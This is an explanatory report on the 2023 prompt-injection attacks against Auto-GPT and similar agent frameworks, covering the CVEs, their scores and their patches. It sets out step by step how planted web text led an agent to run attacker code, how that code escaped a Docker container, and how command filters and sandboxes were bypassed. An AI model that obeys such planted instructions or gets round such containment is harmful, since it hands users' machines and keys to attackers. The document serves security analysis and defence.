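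Knowing about the danger does not seem to help much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 70% among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, compared with 43% among those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The sample was not representative, and the survey cannot show what caused the difference, but it gives a reason to doubt that warning Auto-GPT's users about prompt injection would have been enough.

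Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably careful about approving actions either. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Auto-GPT's users had to judge commands before they ran, which is a different task from reviewing finished code, and skilled programmers were not necessarily in the habit of doing it.

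Individual approval can still protect a careful user. Anthropic's engineers conceded that their automated reviewer missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and wrote that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. Auto-GPT's default mode gave such a person a real chance to stop the attack. It protected everyone else only weakly, because they had to stay alert through a long series of mostly harmless requests.

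Running an agent in a container can make people even less alert. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. Auto-GPT users who had set up Docker could relax for the same reason, because they could expect a bad command to damage only the container.

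## How did the code get from the container to the host computer?

If a user had built Auto-GPT from a copy of its source code, code inside the container could change the file that Docker used to start the container. Positive Security's program rewrote this file and shut Auto-GPT down. When the user next started Auto-GPT, the attacker's code ran on the host.

The attacker's second program, which the short program on the web page downloaded, got the code from the container to the host computer. The attack did not exploit a flaw in Docker, which followed its configuration file correctly, and GPT-4 was not trying to break out.

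The Docker flaw is CVE-2023-37273. A different flaw, CVE-2023-37274, had a similar result for people who ran Auto-GPT directly on their computers.

### Mounted folders

By default, a program in a Docker container cannot see or affect the programs running on the host, and even an administrator account inside the container has far fewer powers than one on the host. But if the container were completely closed, an agent's notes and finished work would disappear when the user removed the container.

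Docker lets users mount a folder from the host so that it also appears inside the container. Both sides use the same files, so changes made in the container immediately appear on the host. Docker's documentation page *Bind mounts* warns that these folders are writable by default and that a program in the container could use them to alter or delete important system files. A user can prevent this by making the mount read-only.

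A container's isolation therefore depends on its configuration. Docker's security guide lists configuration loopholes as one of four main areas to check. Its example is a container with the host's entire file system mounted, which can change anything in it. Docker allows this on the assumption that whoever starts a container is entitled to make that choice. The background service that creates containers normally runs with full administrator rights, and according to the guide, only trusted users should control it. An attacker who can rewrite a trusted user's configuration file gets much of the same control once the user starts a container with it.

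### CVE-2023-37273: the start-up file

Auto-GPT's source code included a `docker-compose.yml` file, which specified how Docker should build and start the container and which folders to mount. The mounted folder was the whole project folder, including `docker-compose.yml` itself. The project's advisory on GitHub confirms that the mount had no write protection.

Mounting the project folder was in line with Docker's advice, which recommends mounts for sharing source code with a container during development so that a programmer can edit the code on the host and run it in the container. The danger came from running the model's programs in that same container. An early copy of Auto-GPT's code on Hugging Face checked whether Auto-GPT was already inside a container and, if so, ran the requested Python file there as an ordinary program. Anything the model ran could therefore change the project's files.

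The escape had four steps:

1. The user approved the injected command, or had approved it in advance, and the attacker's program started inside the container.

2. The program replaced `docker-compose.yml` with a version of its own. This had no immediate effect, because a running container keeps the mounts and powers it had when it started.

3. The program interrupted Auto-GPT's main process, which stopped the container. The user saw Auto-GPT quit.

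4. The user started Auto-GPT again with the usual command, and Docker read the new file. It mounted the host's entire file system, removed most of the container's restrictions and gave it access to the host's running programs. In place of Auto-GPT, it started a command that crossed into the host's environment and ran there.

Positive Security's demonstration only opened a dialog box on the host's screen, which showed the account the code was using and the running containers. A real attacker could have run any other program instead.

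The attacker's program could not start a container with those powers from inside the old one, so it relied on the user, who did so by typing a familiar command. Restarting would have seemed reasonable to someone who hadn't received the summary they asked for, especially since Auto-GPT often failed for ordinary reasons. Someone who had copied the project with Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to source code, could have used it to list the altered files and seen the start-up file among them, but few people would do that every time a program quits.

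"Control of the host" probably meant less on a Mac or Windows computer. Docker usually runs on those systems through Docker Desktop, which puts containers inside a Linux virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. According to Docker, a container with extra powers has them inside the virtual machine and can also reach the host files that the user's settings share. Positive Security's dialog box used a Linux desktop program, so the demonstration is consistent with a computer that runs Linux directly. On a Mac or Windows computer, the same file would probably have given the attacker the virtual machine and the shared files, which could still include the user's documents. Neither Positive Security nor the advisory makes this distinction.

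### Who had the unsafe start-up file

The flaw affected people who copied the source code and started the container from the project folder. Positive Security noted that the official instructions described a different set-up, but thought some users, especially developers, were likely to use the affected one. It did not estimate how many.

In the documented set-up, users created their own `docker-compose.yml`, which downloaded a ready-made copy of Auto-GPT. A later edition of AutoGPT's documentation includes the `docker-compose.yml` for versions up to 0.4.7. This file mounts the workspace, data and log folders but is itself outside them, so code in the container cannot rewrite it.

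Someone could easily have used the wrong file without noticing, because both had the same name and worked with almost the same command. In the later documentation, developers working from the source code start Auto-GPT with the same command as everyone else.

Under the words "If you dare", the documentation also explains how to start Auto-GPT with basic Docker commands, which mount the entire current folder. These commands do not read `docker-compose.yml`, so replacing that file would have had no effect until the user went back to the usual method. But if the folder held the project's source code, an attacker's program could still have altered Auto-GPT itself.

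### CVE-2023-37274: the file name

Users who did not want to run all of Auto-GPT in Docker could start it directly on the host with the `run.sh` or `run.bat` script. Auto-GPT then had the same access to files as any other program the user ran. To run Python code from the model, it created a temporary container that was supposed to have access only to the workspace.

An attacker could bypass this container without breaking out of it. The framework saved the model's program on the host before running it, and the `execute_python_code` command let the model choose the file name. According to the advisory on GitHub, the framework did not check that name.

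In a file path, two dots mean the folder above the current one. A name with several pairs of dots can therefore lead out of the workspace and into another folder, which is called path traversal. `write_to_file` rejected such paths, but `execute_python_code` accepted them and could overwrite any Python file outside the workspace.

Auto-GPT consisted of Python files. The advisory gives the example of replacing `main.py`, a central part of the program. The next time the user started Auto-GPT, the host would run the attacker's version outside the container.

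This attack required the model to copy an unusual file name as well as the code, and a user who read the approval prompt could have seen that name. The attacker might also have had to wait longer, because a program in the temporary container could not stop Auto-GPT to prompt a restart, as the attacker's program could in the Docker version. Positive Security published a working script for the Docker escape but described this attack only as a possibility.

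Positive Security reported the flaw on 20 June 2023, the day after the `execute_python_code` command appeared in version 0.4.1. The summary of its post lists the affected versions as 0.4.1 and 0.4.2, but the overview at the end starts the range at 0.4.0. The summary must be right, because 0.4.0 did not have the command.

OSV's *CVE-2023-37274* (2023) makes a larger error by listing affected versions back to 0.1.0, although its data give only the version that fixed the flaw, not the one that introduced it. The list also omits 0.4.2, which falls within the stated range. Someone checking an old installation against the list could wrongly conclude that it is vulnerable or that it is safe.

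### The container with the OpenAI key

Positive Security found it ironic that Auto-GPT isolated the model's Python code better when users ran the program without Docker. The code then ran in a temporary container that had no interesting files outside the workspace and no access to the user's OpenAI key, the secret string that lets a program use a paid OpenAI account. In the Docker version, the model's code ran in the same container as Auto-GPT, which needed the key to call GPT-4. The start-up files for both the self-built and the documented set-ups passed the user's settings, including the key, into that container.

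The developers may have run the code in Auto-GPT's existing container to protect the host. To create a second container from inside its own, Auto-GPT would have needed access to Docker's background service, and a program that controls that service can take over the host. Using the existing container avoided that danger but exposed everything Auto-GPT had there to the code.

An attacker could therefore do harm without escaping the container or waiting for a restart. They could use the OpenAI key to run up charges on the user's account, and the settings might contain keys to other services. The container had internet access so that Auto-GPT could browse, and the attacker's program could use it to send out whatever it found. In the documented set-up, that included the agent's work, stored data and logs. Ippolito had predicted in April that attackers would get agents like Auto-GPT to leak keys,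 and running code in the container was enough to do that.

In the self-built version, the attacker's program could also read and change the whole project folder. For example, it could have altered Auto-GPT's source code so that every later run sent a copy of its results to the attacker. Removing the container would not have undone this, because the altered files were on the host.

When Auto-GPT itself ran outside Docker, an attacker who stayed inside the temporary container could reach much less than one who got to the host. The workspace could still hold valuable files, such as documents the user had given the agent to analyse. If a firm used Auto-GPT to process customer records, the loss of those records might matter more than an attacker controlling the computer.

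The table shows what an attacker could achieve on each installation route. "Approve" includes approving commands in advance with `y -N` or continuous mode.

| Installation route | Affected versions | What the user had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker, built from the source code | Before 0.4.3 | Approve the command, then start Auto-GPT again | Attacker's code runs on the host |
| Docker, documented set-up | All as of June 2023 | Approve the command | Attacker's code runs in Auto-GPT's container, with the OpenAI key and three shared folders |
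| Directly on the host | 0.4.1 and 0.4.2 | Approve the command, then start Auto-GPT again | Attacker's code runs on the host |
| Directly on the host | 0.4.0 | Approve the command | Attacker's code runs in a temporary container, with the workspace but no OpenAI key |

### How serious the flaws were

GitHub and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated both flaws "high" but gave different scores. Both used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public formula that turns judgements about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10.

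| Flaw | Rated by | Score | Must a user act? | Difficulty of attack | Does the harm spread beyond the flawed component? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-37273 | GitHub | 8.1 | Yes | Low | Yes |
| CVE-2023-37273 | NVD | 8.8 | No | Low | Yes |
| CVE-2023-37274 | GitHub | 7.5 | Yes | High | Yes |
| CVE-2023-37274 | NVD | 7.8 | No | Low | No |

For the start-up file flaw, almost all of the gap between GitHub's and NVD's scores comes from whether a user must act. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2023-37273* (2023), a copy of the record kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows one other difference, which is that NVD expected an attack to disrupt availability more than GitHub did. In the scoring formula, changing only GitHub's answer on user action raises its score from 8.1 to 8.7, and the difference on availability adds the last 0.1.

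The scores for the file name flaw are closer, although the judgements behind them differ more. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2023-37274* (2023), another copy of the official data, shows that NVD considered the attack easy and thought it required no user action. Those two judgements alone would have raised GitHub's score from 7.5 to 8.8, but NVD also judged that the harm stayed within the flawed component, which lowered its score to 7.8.

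GitHub's answers fit the attacks better. Neither flaw let an attacker run code on the host until someone restarted Auto-GPT, and in the default mode the user also had to approve the command. The restart was only a small obstacle, since restarting a program is ordinary behaviour, but it still required a user to act. GitHub was also right that the harm could spread, because code that Auto-GPT was supposed to confine to a container could run on the host.

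The scores are a poor guide to how likely a malicious web page was to succeed. All four ratings describe an attacker who already has some access to the system, which doesn't fit someone who has only published a web page. The raters may have been judging only the move from the container to the host. The advisory for the start-up file flaw takes this approach, describing what malicious Python code can do once Auto-GPT runs it.

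The record for the start-up file flaw also includes an October 2024 assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA rated the possible technical impact as "total" and listed exploitation as "none", which means it knew of no real attacks and no public demonstration. Positive Security had published its script sixteen months earlier, but CISA may have missed it because the record links only to the advisory and the patch. The entry still suggests that CISA knew of no attacks on real users.

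## What did the maintainers fix, and what did they leave open?

Auto-GPT's maintainers fixed all three numbered flaws within two weeks of the first report. They had no fix for the prompt injection that let a web page exploit those flaws. A faulty filter for command-line instructions was also still in the version released that December.

### From report to release

Positive Security reported the code execution, the Docker escape and the console flaw on 14 June 2023, after a week of testing. It used the contact form on Auto-GPT's website and also emailed the founder. The Auto-GPT team confirmed receipt the same day.

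On 19 June the maintainers released versions 0.4.1 and 0.4.2. Neither fixed the reported flaws, and 0.4.1 introduced the file name flaw. The maintainers had accepted the new Python command before they heard from the testers. The report gave them a reason to recheck any new way of running Python, but nobody caught the mistake in the five days before the release.

Positive Security reported the file name flaw by email on 20 June. The project opened a security channel on Discord that day, and the testers used it to report a way around Auto-GPT's lists of allowed and forbidden shell commands. The maintainers merged their first fix a day later and released version 0.4.3 on 28 June. Positive Security published its post on 29 June, and the project published security advisories on 10 July.

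| Weakness | Reported | Fix merged | State in version 0.4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection leading to code execution | 14 June | None | Open |
| Writable start-up file | 14 June | 26 June | Fixed |
| Escape sequences in the console | 14 June | 27 June | Fixed, perhaps incompletely |
| Unchecked file name | 20 June | 21 June | Fixed |
| Shell command lists | 20 June | None | Open |

The maintainers went from report to release in two weeks, which is quick given that security researchers commonly give companies 90 days. But the project, which had more than 300 contributors, apparently had no dedicated place to discuss a security report until six days after the first one arrived. Its volunteers were better at repairing flaws than at noticing them. erik-megarad, who had proposed the command that contained the file name flaw, wrote the fix for the start-up file, and another contributor,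 Wladastic, repaired the Python commands. Positive Security thought it unsurprising that a project moving so fast had security issues.

The project did little to tell users they should upgrade. The notes for Auto-GPT *v0.4.3 alpha*, a test version of the release, called it a "maintenance release" and highlighted changes such as better cost estimates. They listed two of the security fixes among 28 changes, as "Fix up Python execution commands" and "Prevent docker-compose.yml and Dockerfile from being written", and did not mention an attack.

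Projects sometimes keep quiet about a flaw until users have had time to upgrade, because a detailed warning also helps attackers. That reason applied for only one day here, because Positive Security then published its working escape script. For the next eleven days, users could read about the danger in the firm's post, but the project had not published an advisory.

### What each patch prevented

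*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, the survey with a case study of Auto-GPT, describes the file name patch as a check that resolves a file's full path before saving it and filters out attempts to reach a higher folder. After the patch, the model could no longer use `execute_python_code` to replace Auto-GPT's own program files, but it could still use the command to save an attacker's program in the workspace and run it there.

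The start-up file patch stopped code in the container from changing `docker-compose.yml` or the `Dockerfile`, which has the instructions for building the container. According to the survey, the patch used read-only mounts. An attacker's program could still run and shut Auto-GPT down, but the next start would use the original files and give the attacker no new powers.

This patch protected only two files, not the folder around them. A user later complained on GitHub that the start-up file in the source code still shared the whole project folder with the container. The user suggested sharing only folders worth keeping, such as data and logs, as Auto-GPT's official Docker instructions do. The user did not say whether the two files were still read-only. Even if they were, an attacker could have altered the rest of Auto-GPT's source, and the altered code would have run on the host if anyone later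 started the same copy without Docker.

The console patch removed escape sequences from the model's thoughts before Auto-GPT printed them, so a web page could no longer use the known sequences to change the colour of a message or move the cursor. The survey describes the fix as partial because a pattern-matching filter may miss unusual control codes. The filter also didn't remove misleading plain text, although such text would have looked like the model's thoughts rather than a system message.

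The maintainers merged the console fix on 27 June, but the test version's notes, dated the same day, don't mention it. *GHSA-r7f7-qrrv-3fjh* (2023), Auto-GPT's advisory on the flaw, says the final release included the fix.

Someone who upgraded to 0.4.3 and approved an injected command would therefore still have run the attacker's code, and in the Docker version that code could read the OpenAI key. The release removed three of the twenty default commands, `analyze_code`, `write_tests` and `improve_code`, because the developers considered them redundant or better suited to plugins. It kept the commands for browsing the web and running Python.

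### Why the command lists failed

Auto-GPT's access to the shell, the program that runs typed commands, was off by default. Users who turned it on could set an allowlist of the only commands the agent could use, or a denylist of commands it could not use. Both lists were also off by default.

Auto-GPT checked only the first word of the model's command against the list and, if the word passed, gave the whole line to the shell. Because a shell accepts several commands on one line, joined by punctuation, an attacker could put a forbidden command after a harmless permitted one, such as a command that prints a word, and the shell would run both.

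Splitting the line at the punctuation and checking each part would stop the simplest version of this trick. But shells also let one command supply part of another, or assemble a command's name from pieces while the line is running, so a checker would have to interpret the line exactly as the shell does. Even then, checking program names would not show that the line was safe, because many ordinary programs, including Python, can start programs the user hasn't allowed.

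Positive Security concluded that a sound filter was not feasible while Auto-GPT gave the model the full shell language, which the model needed for the more complex commands it tended to write. The firm thought the lists could steer the agent away from certain commands but should not be relied on against an attacker. The survey points out that a model may join commands without any attacker, simply because a task has several steps. The lists could therefore fail to guard even against the agent's own mistakes.

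A better filter would have done little in Docker, because Auto-GPT ran Python by default in the same container, and the model could write a Python program that started the forbidden command. It would have helped more when Auto-GPT ran directly on the host, where Python code ran in a temporary container but shell commands did not. If the user had turned on the shell, only the list and the approval prompt restricted the commands the model could run on the host.

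The weakness received a CVE almost a year after Positive Security reported it. NVD's *CVE-2024-1881 Detail*, published on 6 June 2024, describes the same first-word check and links to a patch. It lists version 0.5.0 as affected and 0.5.1 as fixed, although its description gives the fixed version as "5.1.0", apparently by mistake. The record also leaves out earlier affected versions. Positive Security had found the problem in every version available in June 2023, and 0.5.0 came out on 14 December. Someone still using one of those earlier versions could wrongly conclude from the record that their version was safe.

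Vulnerability databases also disagree about the fix. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-1881* page lists no vendor fix, and the March 2026 survey describes the first-word check as the defence in current versions. NVD links to a patch, which makes both accounts doubtful.

A second record suggests that the filter had changed by 0.5.1 but could still be bypassed. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-6091 Detail* (2024), an attacker could evade the denylist in that version by writing the path to a forbidden program differently. The same path can be written in many ways, for example by adding a step that means "stay in this folder". The denylist compared the text of the path, while the operating system used whichever file the path led to. This trick did not involve joining commands, which fits NVD's account that 0.5.1 had dealt with the earlier problem but does not prove it.

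An allowlist handles odd spellings better than a denylist because it blocks anything not listed. A denylist must include every name someone could use to reach a forbidden program.

The second record is also unreliable about versions. The only vulnerable version named in its description is 0.5.1, but the data field in GCVE (2024) covers only earlier versions. Automated scanners usually read the data field, so they could miss 0.5.1.

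### AutoGPT's record after 2023

By June 2026, Radical Notion's *significant-gravitas autogpt Vulnerabilities* listed 29 CVEs for Auto-GPT since 2023. Most of the later code-execution CVEs have little to do with prompt injection through web pages.

Two other records appeared on the day NVD published the first-word flaw. CVE-2024-1879 is a web flaw of another kind. CVE-2024-1880 is more relevant to prompt injection. The vulnerability list *Significant Gravitas* describes it as command injection in the text-to-speech code for Macs. If that code passed the model's words to the shell, as the entry's title suggests, an injected sentence might have become a command when Auto-GPT read it aloud. The title does not establish that an attacker could do this through a web page.

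From 2025 onwards, many of the records are about the AutoGPT Platform, the commercial successor, which has its own version numbers. Its version 0.4.0 is a different program from the Auto-GPT 0.4.0 that Positive Security attacked. CVELogic's *autogpt platform* describes a flaw, fixed in the platform's 0.4.0, that let user-supplied text reach a templating engine, a tool that fills in documents and can also run code. As in prompt injection, software treated outside text as instructions, but the software was an ordinary program rather than a language model.

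Two flaws of 2026 involved a component that could write Python code to the server and run it, which the developers had marked as disabled. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24780* (2026) reports that the platform did not check the disabled setting when a logged-in user ran the component directly. OSV's *CVE-2026-26020* reports that a user could also bypass the setting by including the component in a larger workflow. The developers fixed this second route in version 0.6.48.

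To carry out these attacks, an attacker needed an account on the platform but did not have to deceive a model. The attacks still resemble the file name flaw of 2023, because in both cases the developers enforced a rule on one route but not another. In 2023, `write_to_file` checked paths, but the newer `execute_python_code` did not.

### Did any patch stop the injection?

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, by Juhee Kim and colleagues, examines five of AutoGPT's CVEs: the three flaws of June 2023, the first-word check and the web flaw CVE-2024-1879. It concludes that all the patches "target downstream consequences" and do not address indirect prompt injection at its source.

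None of the 2023 patches changes what the model reads or how it decides which instructions to follow. The start-up file patch takes effect after the attacker's program is running. The file name patch acts after the model has accepted the attacker's instruction and requested a command. The console patch cleans the model's reply after the page has influenced it. A stronger command filter would have the same limit, because it would act only after the model had chosen a command.

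The word "all" is too broad, because the web flaw did not involve prompt injection. AutoGPT had failed to check where a request came from, and the patch added that check. The finding is correct for the four flaws that a malicious page could exploit through the model.

A maintainer can make a file read-only with a small change and test whether it works, but no comparable change would have made GPT-4 ignore instructions in a web page, so it would be unfair to read the finding as negligence. Kim and colleagues recommend scanning pages for injections and tracking where untrusted text goes, which would have meant adding new parts to the agent. Positive Security saw no reliable solution. The patches were still worthwhile because they limited what an injected command could reach, which turned a possible takeover of the computer into a smaller loss.

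The CVE system also made the open problem less visible. Positive Security listed five weaknesses, and the three with straightforward fixes received CVE numbers in 2023. The prompt injection, which was first on the list and affected every version, was listed without one. A user who upgraded until no open CVE remained could reasonably have believed that the attack no longer worked.

### How much danger were users in?

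A sceptic can say that the danger was mostly theoretical. Auto-GPT was presented as an experiment, often failed at simple tasks and asked for the user's approval before running a command. An attacker also had to get an agent to visit a page containing the injected instructions. Escaping to the host was possible only on some installations and also required a restart.

The point about visiting the page is the best of these. An attacker who put instructions on an ordinary website in June 2023 might have waited a long time for an Auto-GPT user, and longer for one with a vulnerable set-up. It would have been more practical to send the page to someone known to use Auto-GPT.

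Auto-GPT's experimental label is less reassuring because at least one person was using the agent for real work on pages and code that strangers had written. In the replies to the announcement of version 0.4.3, this user described running it in Docker on a Mac and watching it copy code repositories and look people up on LinkedIn. A user could accept the risks in the project's disclaimer without realising that a web page might take control of the agent.

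Auto-GPT's unreliability did not carry over to the attack, and the approval prompt mainly protected users who stayed alert.

Official scores can make the later flaws look more dangerous than they were. NVD gave both command-list flaws 9.8 out of 10, higher than either of the 2023 flaws that gave access to the host. It judged that an attack required no user action, although Auto-GPT asked for approval by default. The scoring system also treats the vulnerable feature as enabled, but the user had to turn on both the shell and the command lists.

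There is no public record of an attack on Auto-GPT users outside tests. Radical Notion reports that none of the project's 29 CVEs is in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Twenty have published exploits. For the denylist flaw, CISA recorded a proof of concept but no real attacks. A statistical forecast in GCVE's record, dated June 2026, put the chance that someone would exploit that flaw in the following 30 days at 0.175%.

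This is good evidence that no large campaign took place, but it could easily miss small attacks. Hobbyists had nobody to report an incident to. Someone whose OpenAI key was stolen might have noticed only a higher bill, which Auto-GPT could also run up without any theft. The catalogue also lists only flaws with a CVE number. An attacker could have used prompt injection to run code in the container and copy the key without exploiting any of those flaws, so even a confirmed theft of this kind would not have appeared there.

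## Did other agent frameworks of 2023 have the same weakness?

Many frameworks of 2023 ran code that a model had written, and outsiders could control that code through the model's input. In most published attacks, the attacker typed instructions directly to the model, but in the attack on Auto-GPT, the attacker planted text on a web page and waited for the agent to read it.

People who type a malicious request into their own copy of Auto-GPT attack only themselves, but if they type the same request into a company's website, the resulting code may run on the company's server.

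### Planted text in a test application

In February 2023, about a month before Auto-GPT came out, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues tested what planted text could make a model with tools do (*More than you've asked for*). They built a chat application that could search the web, view the page the user had open, fetch a web address, read an address book and send email. Each demonstration used some of these tools. All the tools were mock-ups, so searches returned text that the researchers had prepared, and no email was actually sent. GPT-4 was not yet available, so the first tests used an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. A revised version of the paper added GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot.

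In one test, a user asked when Albert Einstein was born. The application searched and received a copy of his Wikipedia article with a sentence hidden in a comment that visitors to the page would not see. The sentence was an instruction to forget the question and search for a code word. That search returned longer instructions, and the model then gave Einstein's date of birth in pirate speech. The hidden sentence took up 34 of the 1,865 tokens in the context, or 1.8%, so a short injection could work in the middle of a long, otherwise normal page.

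Positive Security later used a two-stage attack against Auto-GPT as well. Its second stage was a program that GPT-4 never read, whereas the second stage in the Einstein test was more text for the model to read.

In another test, the model read an email that told it to send the same instructions to everyone in the address book. It looked up the contacts (Alice, Dave and Eve) and sent the message to all three. This shows that a model would forward an attack, but it is weaker evidence that the attack would keep spreading, because no second agent read the forwarded message. The copy also had an unfilled placeholder where it should have repeated the full text, so the next agent might have forwarded something useless.

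In a third test, the model saved part of an injection in its long-term notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked about the previous conversation. It then read its notes and followed the injection again.

Some attacks worked badly. When the injected text told the model to find out the user's real name and leak it through a search query, the older models often did not ask for the name or send it. One obstacle was that the application discarded search results and other tool output after each answer, keeping only the answer. The researchers got around this by making the model repeat the injection in its answer. Auto-GPT kept the results of earlier commands in the context, so an attacker did not need that trick against it.

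Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates, but in the revised version of their paper they reported that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. Unlike Positive Security's payload, a request to speak like a pirate did not have to reach the model word for word.

The researchers compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. They reasoned that a model trained to follow instructions behaves somewhat like a computer that people program in ordinary language, so giving it a stranger's text is like running a stranger's program. An agent's developer should therefore treat opening a web page with the same caution as running an unknown program, even though most people hesitate only at the program.

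The comparison is imperfect because a computer follows a program exactly, while these models often lost track of the attacker's instructions. The injected text was also limited to what the application's tools allowed, and the mock tools could not run programs. Auto-GPT had a command for running Python, so the comparison was almost literal in its case. The revised paper left attacks on autonomous agents to future work.

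### LangChain and its arithmetic component

The researchers built the first version of their application with LangChain, an open-source library for making software that uses language models. Developers can import ready-made parts instead of writing every prompt and all the code that handles the model's replies. Some of these parts are agents, in which the model chooses the next tool. Others, called chains, follow a fixed sequence, such as putting the user's question into a prompt, calling the model and passing its reply to another program. A flaw in one of these parts could affect every application that used it.

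One chain, LLMMathChain, answered math questions. Language models make mistakes in arithmetic, so the chain had the model write Python code for the calculation and then ran the code. This is a sensible way to answer a question such as "What is the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers?"

NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, published in August 2023, explains how the company's security testers exploited it. Instead of asking a mathematical question, they told the model to repeat a piece of code exactly. The model did, and the chain ran the code with `exec`, a Python function that executes text as a program. The testers' code displayed the contents of a file, but they could have run almost any Python code this way. The developers had assumed that a prompt about mathematics would lead the model to write only mathematical code.

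This chain was an easier target than Auto-GPT. The attacker's code passed through one model call instead of two, and the model was already prompted to write Python. The chain also ran the code without human approval.

MITRE's official record of the flaw, *CVE-2023-29374* (5 April 2023), lists LangChain versions up to 0.0.131 as affected. NVIDIA says the flaw was fixed in version 0.0.141. The versions in between may also be vulnerable, because the record may list only the newest version its writers knew of.

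The danger of letting an agent run model-written Python was public before Auto-GPT's release. Someone reported it on LangChain's GitHub page on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA requested a CVE number at the end of March because the flaw was severe and LangChain had not promptly fixed it.

CISA later scored the flaw 9.8 out of 10, higher than any score for Auto-GPT's 2023 flaws. The score is based on an attacker who can reach the component over a network without an account or another person's help. Those conditions hold for a public website that passes visitors' questions to LLMMathChain, but not for someone using the chain alone on a laptop, because nobody else could type the attack.

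LangChain had a similar flaw in PALChain, which solved word problems by having the model write a short program. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) reports that an attacker could use PALChain to run arbitrary code through the same `exec` function. All versions before 0.0.236 were vulnerable, so the flaw remained long after the developers had fixed LLMMathChain.

In the published attacks on both chains, the attacker typed the malicious request.

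### Web requests and database queries

NVIDIA exploited two more LangChain chains, which NVIDIA called plug-ins, and neither ran Python. The attacks worked because each chain had the model write a request to another system and then sent that request.

APIChain answered questions using a web service. The model read the service's documentation and wrote the web address to request. NVIDIA's testers typed a new query with a different address, and the application fetched that address instead. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. It can be serious because a company's server may be able to open internal pages that outsiders cannot, and the attacker can have the server fetch them.

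SQLDatabaseChain turned a question into a database query. The testers told the model to ignore its instructions and write a query of their choice, which the chain then ran. An attacker could read or change anything the application's database account could. The usual remedy for SQL injection, sending the query and the user's text separately, is hard to apply when a model writes the whole query.

Both attacks still worked in version 0.0.193, which NVIDIA tested before publishing. LangChain then removed the affected chains from its core library, although developers could still import them from older versions. NVIDIA stressed that the core library was not at fault and thought LangChain had provided the chains largely as examples. But supplying working example code encourages developers to build on it.

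NVIDIA's testers typed all three attacks themselves. The company noted that text from outside sources could also reach such plug-ins, which is plausible. If an agent took a calculation from a web page and passed it to LLMMathChain, the page's author could supply code instead. The agent would have to copy the code accurately, as GPT-4 did in the attack on Auto-GPT, and NVIDIA did not test whether it would.

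### A search across eleven frameworks

The broadest evidence comes from *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023). RCE, or remote code execution, means running code on someone else's computer from a distance. The researchers first looked for flaws in frameworks, then attacked applications that might have inherited them.

Their software, LLMSmith, started with functions that run code, such as `exec`, and traced the calls to them back through the framework until it reached a function that application developers use and that accepts text from a user. In LangChain, for example, a function for asking questions about a spreadsheet led to `exec` in a few steps. LLMSmith found 51 such paths in less than a minute. The researchers then checked each path by hand, because an attacker may not be able to control what reaches the end of it. They found that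 44 could lead to arbitrary code execution.

The latest version of the study reports 20 flaws in 11 frameworks, though the flaws were in only ten of them, because the researchers found none in Auto-GPT. Nineteen of the flaws allowed code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) gives the study's earlier count of 13 flaws in six frameworks.

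An attacker could exploit 17 of the 20 flaws by typing a prompt. Two others required the application to load a malicious file, and one required a request to the framework's programming interface. An attacker could plant such a file, but ordinary code processed it, so no model had to follow the attacker's instructions. The study did not test text that an agent finds while browsing.

LangChain had five of the flaws, including the one in PALChain. MetaGPT, which divides a project among several model-driven agents, is probably the most similar to Auto-GPT on the list. It had two of the flaws, both of which let a typed prompt lead to code execution.

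PandasAI, a tool for asking questions about tables of data, had three flaws even though its developers ran the code written by the model in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocked certain words and functions. Liu and colleagues escaped the sandbox by using ordinary features of Python to reach the blocked functions indirectly. They also had to override PandasAI's own prompt, which surrounded the user's question with a long description of the data and the task, because a short malicious request often failed inside that longer text.

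The researchers think that the long prompt drew the model's attention away from the attack, or that the model's safety training made it refuse. They did not test this by varying the prompt's length. Either way, the protection was accidental, like the protection Auto-GPT got from summarising web pages, and the researchers overcame it with a more forceful request.

### Why the study found nothing in Auto-GPT

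LLMSmith found two paths to code execution in Auto-GPT 0.4.7, released after the June 2023 fixes. Liu and colleagues did not count them as flaws because Auto-GPT ran the code in a Docker container, isolated from the host's files.

Despite this finding, a malicious web page may still have been able to run code, because the study's definition covered text supplied by the application's user, whereas Positive Security's attack used text from a web page. The researchers also treated the container as sufficient protection, although an attacker's program inside it could still do harm. They wrote that Auto-GPT used a separate container each time it ran code, but that was true only when Auto-GPT itself ran outside Docker.

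The researchers did not think containers were completely secure either. They cited the flaw involving Auto-GPT's start-up file as an example of how an attacker could escape from one.

### Attacks on 51 applications

A flaw in a framework harms people only if an application exposes it. Liu and colleagues searched GitHub for six vulnerable functions from LangChain, LlamaIndex (a library for connecting models to data) and PandasAI, and found 453 projects that used them. Most were not running on a public website. The researchers ended up with 24 working applications whose source code they could read. They added 27 closed-source applications, found mainly by searching directories of AI applications for terms such as "data analysis" and "csv".

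The researchers tested each application in stages. They first checked that it worked, then asked it for results that a language model can't reliably produce without running code, such as the hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of a random string, because some applications produced believable but fake output for code they had never run. Next, they tried a harmless system command, such as one that lists files. If that failed, they added text to override the application's instructions or rewrote the code to avoid its restrictions. Finally, they tested whether the server could contact an outside computer and download a program that would give an attacker lasting control.

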